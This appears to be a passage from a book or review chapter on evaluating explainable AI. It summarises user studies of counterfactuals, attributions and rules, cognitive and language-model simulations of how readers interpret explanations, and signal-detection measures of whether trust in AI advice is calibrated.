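Hase and Bansal ran the first careful comparison in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They collected 2,166 predictions about two models from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors, prototypes, a step-by-step path of edits that changed the model's answer (a kind of counterfactual), and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy,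 in percentage points, after people saw explanations, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both models.

| | Census records | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors (rules) | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
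| Prototypes (examples) | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Path of edits | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and even these are weak evidence, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance. The margins of error are also wide enough that almost any of the methods could have a useful benefit that the study missed. The study does show that none of these forms reliably makes a model easy to predict. On the census records, people gave prototypes the lowest average rating (4.20 out of 7), although prototypes were the only form with a clear benefit in counterfactual simulation.

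A rule doesn't help people predict a model's answer when the input no longer meets the rule's condition. In one test, the model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. People then had to predict the model's answer for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the rule no longer applied. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers for this review were right.

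### Counterfactuals against "because"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested one-sentence explanations of an app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a third saw only the app's answer. The 127 participants predicted the app's answers for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the right answer and their group's explanation, if it had one. They then predicted the answers for 40 more people without help.

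| | Counterfactual | Causal | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

Counterfactuals helped people predict the app's answers slightly better than seeing the answer alone did, but not clearly better than causal explanations did. People were still much more satisfied with counterfactuals, and they trusted the app more when it gave them. They were no more satisfied with causal explanations than with no explanation, perhaps because a causal explanation such as "he drank 4 units" only repeated a number already on the screen.

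The two sentences also differed in content. "3 units instead of 4" shows where the limit is for John, whereas "because he drank 4 units" doesn't. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) removed the numbers to make the comparison fairer. People read either "if she had drunk more units" or "because she drank few units". Some participants were given a chemical-safety app instead, which was the alcohol app with its inputs renamed so that nobody could use what they knew about drinking.

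In the first experiment, 177 people again rated counterfactuals more helpful, but predictions were equally accurate with either form. Familiarity made more difference: people got 66% of predictions right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals. When Celar and Byrne later reversed all the app's answers, the people judging alcohol did worse than those judging chemicals. Their accurate knowledge of alcohol now hindered them, much as common sense about lending hindered people with Chromik's odd loan model.

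In another experiment, 173 people imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals matched the app's verdicts more often overall, but counterfactuals helped only when the verdict was "under the limit" or "safe". When the verdict was bad, people matched it more often after causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation may have more effect when it mentions the bad outcome, as "he was over the limit because…" does.

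A loan refusal is a bad outcome, so this result doesn't support the usual practice of explaining refusals with counterfactuals. It also isn't strong evidence against the practice, because deciding whether it is safe to drive is very different from deciding how to get a loan. Neither study asked people to find a change that would reverse a decision, which is what counterfactuals are meant to help people do.

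### Reading more into an explanation than is there

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation doesn't tell them. In the study, 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. For each kind, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false.

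| Explanation | Correct about what it stated |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% |
| Bar chart of each input's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself (a formula or a decision tree) | 50% |

People did worse on the unstated information with every form of explanation. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell. From the bar chart, which showed only how much the model used each input overall, people inferred whether an input raised or lowered the risk. From counterfactuals and the two-input chart, they inferred that the inputs shown were the most important ones. Our applicant would make this last mistake if she read only that $48,000 would have been enough.

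People who were right about what an explanation stated were more confident than those who were wrong. With the bar chart and the model itself, the pattern reversed for unstated information, and people who jumped to a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't know.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading. The answer options may have produced part of that pattern, because "cannot infer" was always wrong for stated information and right for unstated information. If a confusing form led people to choose "cannot infer" more often, they would automatically score worse on stated information and better on unstated information. On average, participants chose it for fewer than two of the eight questions, though it was correct for four. The least confident participants chose it only slightly more often, which is some evidence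 against this problem, but that compares people rather than forms of explanation. The questions also differed between forms. The ranking of the forms is therefore doubtful, but the general finding is harder to dismiss, since most people claimed to know things that none of the explanations stated.

### Comparisons since 2025

Newer studies have not shown that one form of explanation is best. In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people decided on loan applications with no AI, with the AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four explanations: similar cases, SHAP values, an Anchors rule or three DiCE counterfactuals. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand, but counterfactuals improved the accuracy of their decisions overall, while SHAP values did not. The study didn't test whether people could predict what the model would do.

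Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder, while Warren's liked them a lot, probably because the two studies presented them differently. Warren's counterfactuals were single sentences that changed one input, and the alternative was an even less informative sentence. Cau and Spano's participants had to compare three altered applications, each with eleven attributes. A reader's experience of a counterfactual depends on its length and layout as well as its content.

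The choice of algorithm can also matter within one form of explanation. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, had people choose a diet for a fictional alien with counterfactuals from DiCE, counterfactuals from the team's own method, or no explanations. The team's method, which uses people's feedback to decide what to change, led to better performance and understanding, and higher satisfaction and trust. However, the analysis included only 70 of the 101 participants, and researchers may be inclined to favour their own method, so other researchers need to repeat the study.

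Other recent work has similar findings. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* found no significant gain in understanding from the usual single-value counterfactuals. Bin Rawshan and colleagues have compared rules with weights in a much larger study than Hase and Bansal's. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the earlier research as mixed, with some forms of explanation improving people's predictions and others having no effect or making them worse, depending on the data.

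### Which form for which purpose

Since the experiments don't settle the matter, the best guide is what information each form contains.

Someone who wants to reapply needs counterfactuals, because the other forms of explanation don't state a target. A range ("debts of 30% or less") is better than a single value, provided the bank has checked that every value in it would work. The letter should also mention any condition she is likely to break while trying to reach the target, such as staying in the same job.

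An attribution shows someone looking for a mistake which figures on file to check first. If the bank had recorded her debts as 45% when they were 25%, "Debts: 45%, the main reason" would lead her to the error.

A loan officer who sees hundreds of cases has time to learn how the model behaves. Attributions are a reasonable choice for ordinary tables of data, since LIME produced the one clear gain on such data in Hase and Bansal's study. Rules are more useful when the officer wants to know which other applicants the model will treat the same way, as long as the screen also shows how often the rule fails. Examples are useful when the officer knows the past cases well enough to see how the new one differs. But examples and rules can persuade people to follow a wrong prediction, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

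Many readers have more than one purpose. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggest pairing forms so that each corrects the mistake the other invites. An attribution tells the reader which input counted most, and a counterfactual tells her what change would be enough. For our applicant, the pair might read:

*Your debts were the main reason we refused your application. Our records show that they are 45% of your income, compared with 30% for the average applicant. Your income of $36,000 also counted against you, and your four years in your job counted in your favour. With the same income and the same time in your job, we would have approved you if your debts had been 30% of your income or less.*

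This is accurate for the invented model, and it gives her something to check and something to do. The pairing is still only a proposal, as it had not yet been tested on users. Hase and Bansal's combination of four methods brought no clear improvement, though it contained far more than this letter does. A bank could cheaply test whether the pairing helps by sending the letter to one group of volunteers and only its last sentence to another, then asking both groups which factor counted most and whether the bank would approve her at $48,000 in a new job. The best answer to the second question is "I can't tell", because the letter doesn't contain that information.

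## Predicting how readers will interpret an explanation

Testing a refusal letter on volunteers shows the bank how people interpret that letter. If the bank then replaces the letter's counterfactual explanation with a rule, or retrains its model on different inputs, it has to recruit more volunteers, because the first scores don't show why the letter worked. Some researchers therefore try to predict what a reader will conclude from an explanation. They build a cognitive model, a set of equations or a program that represents the steps by which a person gets from an explanation to a belief about the AI, and check its output against real people's answers.

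### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Yang and colleagues built a cognitive model of how people interpret heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced an AI's label. They assume that people first expect the AI to label a picture as they would themselves (belief projection), then compare the AI's heatmap with the one they would have given.

Suppose the AI has labelled a picture either "toaster" or "quill". A reader thinks it looks more like a toaster, so she puts the probability that the AI chose "quill" at only 0.3. Then she sees the heatmap. Bayes' rule gives her new probability:

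P(quill | heatmap) = P(heatmap | quill) × P(quill) / [P(heatmap | quill) × P(quill) + P(heatmap | toaster) × P(toaster)]

P(quill) is her starting belief, the prior. P(heatmap | quill) is the likelihood, meaning how likely she would be to give this heatmap herself as the reason for saying "quill". The theory calculates it, up to a constant that cancels out, from how similar the AI's heatmap is to hers:

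likelihood = exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they highlight no pixels in common. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to apply what they know about one thing to another declines roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. The number λ sets how steep the decline is.

Say the AI's heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to the map she would draw for "quill" and 0.2 to the one she would draw for "toaster", and λ is 5:

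quill: exp(−5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.368

toaster: exp(−5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.018

P(quill | heatmap) = 0.3 × 0.368 / (0.3 × 0.368 + 0.7 × 0.018) ≈ 0.90

She now thinks the AI almost certainly said "quill". Writing the same rule in odds makes it easier to see what moved her:

new odds = old odds × exp[λ × (similarity for quill − similarity for toaster)]

Only the difference between the two similarities matters. If an AI is choosing between two breeds of dog, a heatmap that covers the whole dog fits both labels equally well, so the reader learns nothing from it.

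Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, 30 that an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled wrongly. People chose which of two labels the classifier had given. One group of 41 saw only the pictures, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 also saw heatmaps. A further 137 people marked the regions they thought important for one label or the other, and their averaged drawings represented the heatmap a reader would have given.

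Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, about twice as often as it was. They correctly predicted the AI's label for 86% of the pictures it got right but only 33% of those it got wrong. With heatmaps, these figures were 83% and 47%. The heatmaps therefore helped people anticipate mistakes, though still only about as well as a coin toss would, and they made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 pictures.

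The 73% fits belief projection but is weak evidence for it. People find these pictures easy, so they may expect the AI to be right rather than to agree with them. Testing pictures that people often get wrong would distinguish the two expectations. Bonezzi's experiments also raise some doubt, because participants projected their own reasoning onto judges but not clearly onto algorithms.

The cognitive model predicted well which pictures people would find hard. Across the 89 pictures, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often people named the AI's label, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Some of that success comes from the prior, which is other people's answers about the same pictures. A better test of the theory is to remove one part of the model at a time and see how much worse the predictions get.

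| Change to the cognitive model | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignore the heatmap and use only the prior | 0.014 |
| Compare the maps by adding up pixel differences | 0.005 |
| Stop the likelihood from falling steadily as similarity falls | 0.015 |

All three changes made the predictions significantly worse. Using the wrong curve was about as bad as ignoring the heatmap, while changing the similarity measure mattered much less.

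For one set of heatmaps, it would be easier to run a user study than to apply the theory. Yang and colleagues recruited 240 people to make the drawings, though they later excluded many of them, and only 59 to try out the heatmaps. The drawings start to save effort when a developer wants to compare ten heatmap methods on the same pictures, but only if the value of λ, which the researchers fitted to answers about a single method, also works for the other nine.

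### Why rules and weights suit different data

Readers can get an impression from a heatmap at a glance, but a table of weights or a decision tree takes more work, and people use different strategies to read one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had the 24 students in their first study think aloud as they worked on the wine and mushroom tasks. The weights worked as in the invented bank's formula, and the sign of the total gave the answer. The researchers identified seven strategies and built them into a cognitive model called CoXAM. The table shows how often each strategy succeeded in CoXAM's simulations with the explanation on screen.

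| Task | Explanation | What the reader does | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Rules | Follows the tree from the top, comparing values with cut-offs | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Predict the AI's answer | Weights | Does rough sums with the attributes that matter most | 64.6% | 48.6% |
| Predict the AI's answer | Weights | Skips the sums and goes by which attributes look high or low | 49.4% | 75.5% |
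| Change the AI's answer | Rules | Moves one value past a cut-off in the tree | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| Change the AI's answer | Weights | Calculates how far one value must move | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| Change the AI's answer | Weights | Guesses how far to move an attribute that seems influential | 44.9% | 50.3% |
| Change the AI's answer | Either | Repeats a change from an earlier case | 32.7% | 20.9% |

CoXAM has a simulated memory, in which a fact is easier to recall if the reader has used it often and recently. For prediction tasks, it also simulates how a person weighs evidence, with clear cases taking less time and producing fewer errors than close ones. It then scores each strategy:

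value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

Here γ is how much accuracy this reader would give up to save a second of thinking. On the wine data, judging attributes by eye is right 75.5% of the time and takes about 11.2 seconds, while following the tree is right 72.1% of the time and takes 8.7 seconds. Judging by eye is 3.4 percentage points more accurate but takes 2.5 seconds longer. A reader who would give up more than about 1.4 points to save a second should follow the tree, and CoXAM's simulated readers mostly did so when they had seen both kinds of explanation. The researchers roughly estimated the reading and calculation times, at one second to read a number and two to do a sum.

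Among the 340 people in the main study, those given rules correctly predicted the AI's answer for mushrooms 78.7% of the time with the explanation on screen, compared with 65.6% for those given weights. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, and the attributes affected the answer in less straightforward ways, which are hard to describe well with a weighted sum. On the wine data, people given weights did better once the explanation was off the screen, predicting correctly 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those given rules.

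Hiding the rules cut people's accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. CoXAM offers a plausible reason. To follow a three-level tree from memory, a reader has to recall ten facts: an attribute, a cut-off and the next branch at each level, plus the final answer. A reader who recalled each fact 95% of the time would recall all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), whereas someone who forgets one of six weights can still use the other five.

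When people had to find a change that would reverse the AI's answer for a wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the two did not differ significantly. Comparing these figures directly with the prediction scores exaggerates the difficulty, because guessing gets half of the predictions right and finding a change has no such baseline. People also got no feedback in this part. CoXAM's best estimate is that people given rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, which is quick but usually fails.

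The simulations also suggest a fault in the explanations themselves. On the wine data, moving a value past a cut-off changed the tree's answer 61.3% of the time but the AI's only 33.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen cases where the explanation and the AI agreed 90% of the time, but that agreement evidently didn't extend to the altered cases. Many readers who appeared to misunderstand the tree may have followed it correctly in cases where it was wrong about the AI. In a user study that recorded only whether the AI's answer changed, these cases would have been mistaken for reader errors.

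Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and test, CoXAM's average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 when the task was to predict the AI's answer and 0.72 when it was to change that answer. These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound, because the researchers adjusted three settings to fit each participant's answers and then compared the simulated averages with averages of the same answers. Yang and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect, since they predicted responses to each picture using a λ fitted to the other 88.

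### How readers use a single case's scores

CoXAM's explanations described the AI in general. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied local explanations, which describe individual decisions, using a bar for each of five attributes. In one version, the bars showed only each attribute's importance. In the other, they also showed which answer it favoured. CoAX's simulated readers remember earlier cases and predict the AI's answer from the most similar ones. Similarity falls exponentially as the differences between cases grow, as in Yang's theory. Memories also fade, so a case four times as old counts half as much.

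The researchers again identified the strategies by listening to students, this time 20 of them. When the bars showed a direction, everyone added up the evidence for each answer. When the bars showed only importance, people had to supply the direction themselves, and their methods differed. Some remembered which way each attribute had pushed the answer before. Others looked for past cases that matched on the most important attributes. A few treated the importance scores as facts about the wine. One of them reasoned that if "Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", the answer must be type 1. Some gave up on the bars. When the researchers fitted CoAX to data from 335 new participants, it classified 22–35% of the sessions with importance bars on screen as ones in which the participant ignored the bars.

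People's own scores for predicting the AI were as follows:

| | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars with direction, on screen | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance bars, on screen | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Bars with direction, now hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance bars, now hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never saw an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because people can more or less read off the AI's answer by adding up bars that show a direction. On the forest data, people who scored 95% with the bars scored 57% without them, about the same as people who had never seen any. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that people benefit lastingly from having seen explanations, but in their detailed comparisons, only one of the six gains and losses measured with the explanations hidden is statistically clear, the one for importance bars on the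 wine data.

CoAX mostly ranked the conditions correctly, with a correlation of 0.988 between simulated and real averages, but a correlation can be high even when all the simulated scores are too low. On the income data, CoAX predicted that people without explanations would score 61%, but they scored 68%. For bars with a direction, a small general-purpose neural network also beat CoAX on a measure that penalises complicated models. CoAX's advantage is that its settings can be interpreted, so a developer can see which strategy led to a wrong answer.

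The researchers also used simulated people to run experiments that would have been expensive with real people. They predicted, for example, that showing more attributes makes an AI harder to predict when there is no explanation, but easier to predict when the explanation uses bars that show a direction. That prediction covers up to nine attributes, but CoAX was fitted to people who saw five. Real readers might get tired of adding up nine bars, or look only at the longest two.

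### Language models as simulated readers

Instead of writing a cognitive model, a developer can prompt a language model to answer as a reader would. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models Celar and Byrne's questions about alcohol limits and chemical safety. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

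Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried this on a larger scale, with 14 language models and adapted versions of five human studies. They checked how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched the human ranking. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the best.

This is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, and half of those orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct one, so a language model that guessed would often score well. Two of Anthropic's Claude models scored −0.5 on one of these studies. The correct order is also sometimes doubtful. The order taken from Warren's study put counterfactual explanations first, then causal explanations, then no explanation, but the study didn't find a clear difference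 between the first two. A language model that put causal explanations first could therefore be marked down unfairly.

A language model can also be too capable to stand in for a human reader. In one text-classification task, the models scored so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis. This problem will probably get worse as language models improve, at least for tasks where ability matters more than opinion.

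Researchers who use language models this way mostly present them as a first step. *ConSim* (2025) used them to test explanations based on recognisable concepts, and describes the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study. Outside explanation research, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of an AI agent with real users from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable.

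### Screening explanations before a user study

Cognitive models are most useful for ruling out bad designs and working out why they are bad. A bank choosing among six screens for its loan officers could drop one that requires them to remember a three-level tree. CoAX's results suggest that "debts and income mattered most" is a poor sentence for a refusal letter, because readers have to guess which way each factor counted. Adding "against you" would tell them. CoXAM's simulations suggest telling readers of the wine weights to judge by eye instead of doing the sums. A language model might rank the six screens faster, but its explanation of why one failed may not describe how it reached its own answers, let alone how a person would.

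Screening can miss faults. CoXAM and CoAX assume the reader has already taken in the content of an explanation, so they would not detect that a chart's labels are too small. *See What I Mean?* (2025) treats legibility and readability as requirements separate from interpretability. That is a useful reminder to check them, but the paper doesn't predict what readers will conclude.

The tasks were also very simple, with six attributes in CoXAM, five in CoAX, and two possible AI answers in both. A loan model may use dozens of inputs, and an officer deciding whether to follow its score has to do more than predict it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say in both papers that developers still need to test explanations on real users.

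The strongest reason to do so is that a simulated reader can only use the strategies programmed into it. Those strategies came from 44 undergraduates with nothing at stake. None of them suspected that the AI had turned them down because of their age, as Jane did, so no simulated reader would search the letter for signs of it. CoXAM's main study also excluded 300 people, and CoAX's excluded 165, for failing questions about how to read the display. Such exclusions are normal in an experiment, but a bank can't exclude customers who don't understand its letter.

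## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Loan officers who can predict a model's answer still have to decide whether to follow it. More trust helps only if they trusted the model too little before. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, made this point about autopilots, ships and factory controls. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

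Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other properties of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system gets better or worse. An officer whose trust has poor resolution would trust a model that was right 65% of the time about as much as one that was right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust varies with the part of the system or the situation. For example, an officer might trust the model on salaried applicants but not on self-employed ones.

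An officer whose trust matches the model's accuracy on average can still decide badly. If a model is right about 80% of applications and an officer follows it on a random 80% of them, the officer will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Following the model every time would have given 80%. To do better than the model, the officer has to override it mostly on applications it gets wrong.

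### Trust, agreement and accuracy

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but their answers are only a rough guide to their behaviour. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

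*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's answers on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People tended to report relying on the AI more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence.

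Agreement, the share of cases in which people's final answer matches the AI's, measures what people do, but it goes up whether they accept more right answers or more wrong ones. Decision accuracy can improve because people copy a good AI, even if they haven't learned when to overrule it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, and only eight reported the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

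Reporting two simple figures avoids much of this confusion. One is how often people agree with the AI when it is right. The other is the recovery rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replace with correct ones.

### An explanation that persuades without informing

In a hypothetical experiment, an AI answers 200 yes/no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, and gets 100 right and 100 wrong. One group of people sees only its answers, and another also sees an explanation of each. Without explanations, people accept 70 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 84 of the right answers and 68 of the wrong ones.

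| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 60% | 76% |
| Agreement when the AI is right | 70% | 84% |
| Recovery rate when the AI is wrong | 50% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.26 | −0.73 |

A developer who measured only agreement would report a gain of 16 percentage points, although people's decisions became slightly less accurate. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers but did not help them see which were wrong.

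The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the "signal" is that the AI is right. Each answer gives a person some impression of being right, and the person accepts it if that impression is strong enough. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and the response bias c shows how willing the person is to accept advice in general. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply both to advice from AI:

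d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) + Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into 0.52, 68% into 0.47 and 84% into 0.99. Without explanations, d′ is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. With them, it is 0.99 − 0.47, which is about 0.53 when calculated from the unrounded values. Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have a d′ of 0, and someone who accepted 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones would have a d′ of about 2. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice.

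Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would be simpler, but that gap always shrinks as people approach accepting everything. Here it shrinks from 20 points to 16, which makes it look as if the explanations made people slightly worse at telling the answers apart. d′ allows for this shrinkage by assuming that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It also can't be calculated when a person accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half an answer to each count to prevent this.

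The invented experiment is too small to prove that the explanations taught people nothing. If all the answers are independent, the rise in agreement is far larger than chance would normally produce, but the change in d′ could be anything from about −0.5 to +0.5. A real study would need several times as many answers to rule out a moderate improvement in discrimination.

How willing people *should* be to accept advice depends on how often it is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the strength of evidence a person should require before changing an answer:

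threshold = (chance the answer is right / chance it is wrong) × (stakes if it is right / stakes if it is wrong)

If the answer is right, the stakes are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of changing it; if it is wrong, they are the benefit of correcting it plus the harm of missing the error. When a loan model is right 90% of the time and the stakes are equal in both cases, a loan officer should overrule it only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. This threshold falls from 9 to 1 if the stakes are nine times as high when the model is wrong. On this account, overreliance means accepting answers too readily given the stakes.

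In the invented experiment, right and wrong answers are equally common, so the best c is 0 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Even with c at 0, people with a d′ of 0.52 would be right only about 60% of the time. Telling them to be more careful would undo the harm the explanations did, but it couldn't make them much more accurate than that. To improve further, they would have to get better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

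*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data, shows why this is worth checking separately. Adding plain-language explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

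### What people would have answered alone

A person can agree with a model's right answer without relying on the model. Suppose two loan officers each end up agreeing with the model on 80 of the 100 applications it gets right. The first had already reached the right decision on those 80 and never changed an answer. The second started with 40 right decisions and switched to the model's answer on another 40. Only the second officer used the advice, even though their final agreement is the same.

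Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer twice, before and after they see what the AI recommends. They leave out cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, because nobody can observe who relied on whom. The remaining cases give two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out in full:

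relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The first officer received correct advice after 20 wrong first answers and corrected none of them, so the officer's relative AI reliance is 0%. The second officer corrected 40 out of 60, or 67%. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both ratios.

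The two ratios should be reported separately because they can move in opposite directions, and an average could hide both changes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw only which features mattered. But the people who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

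Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used similar ratios in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. When the advice differed from their own answer, people took 66% of the right advice and resisted 44% of the wrong advice. When the model's least certain words were highlighted, people resisted 62% of the wrong advice but took only 52% of the right advice. The drop in right advice taken was not statistically significant, though it suggests the highlights may have made people warier of all advice. Across all conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

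Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of taking right advice by the rate of taking wrong advice. This single score can mislead. Someone who takes 10% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong advice scores 2, and so does someone who takes 90% and 45%. If half the advice is right and people who reject advice always choose the opposite answer, the first person is right 52.5% of the time and the second 72.5%.

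Schemmer's ratios also leave out cases in which the person's initial decision and the model's advice are both wrong. For example, an officer may wrongly want to refuse a loan, and the model's wrong advice to refuse it may keep the officer from reconsidering. The recovery rate includes such cases, so researchers should report it too.

Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it makes people think before they see the advice, which could reduce overreliance. They chose it partly because paid volunteers who see the question and the advice together may not bother to think. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer. The results of those 20 studies may therefore be too optimistic for a bank whose software shows the model's score as soon as an officer opens the file.

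Underreliance is sometimes a bigger problem than overreliance. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, with more than 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. By the formulas above, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were also reluctant to take any advice.

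The two numbers can suggest different remedies. In one of the ten sets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87%, so they would have done better by accepting more advice. In another, people were right about the tone of book reviews 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They were already about as willing to take advice as they should have been, but they needed to discriminate better between good and bad advice.

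### The value of an explanation

Pooled experiments show no clear overall benefit from explanations, so a developer whose explanation fails will want to know whether it was badly designed or had no useful information to add. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher must specify the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is best, and a score for each combination of action and facts.

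The researcher then compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome and always picks the action with the best expected score. Suppose a bank gives one point for each correct loan decision. Approving everyone would be right 60% of the time, while an ideal reasoner with the applicants' files would be right 85% of the time. Loan officers who see the file and the model's answer are right 78% of the time, and adding an explanation raises this to 80%.

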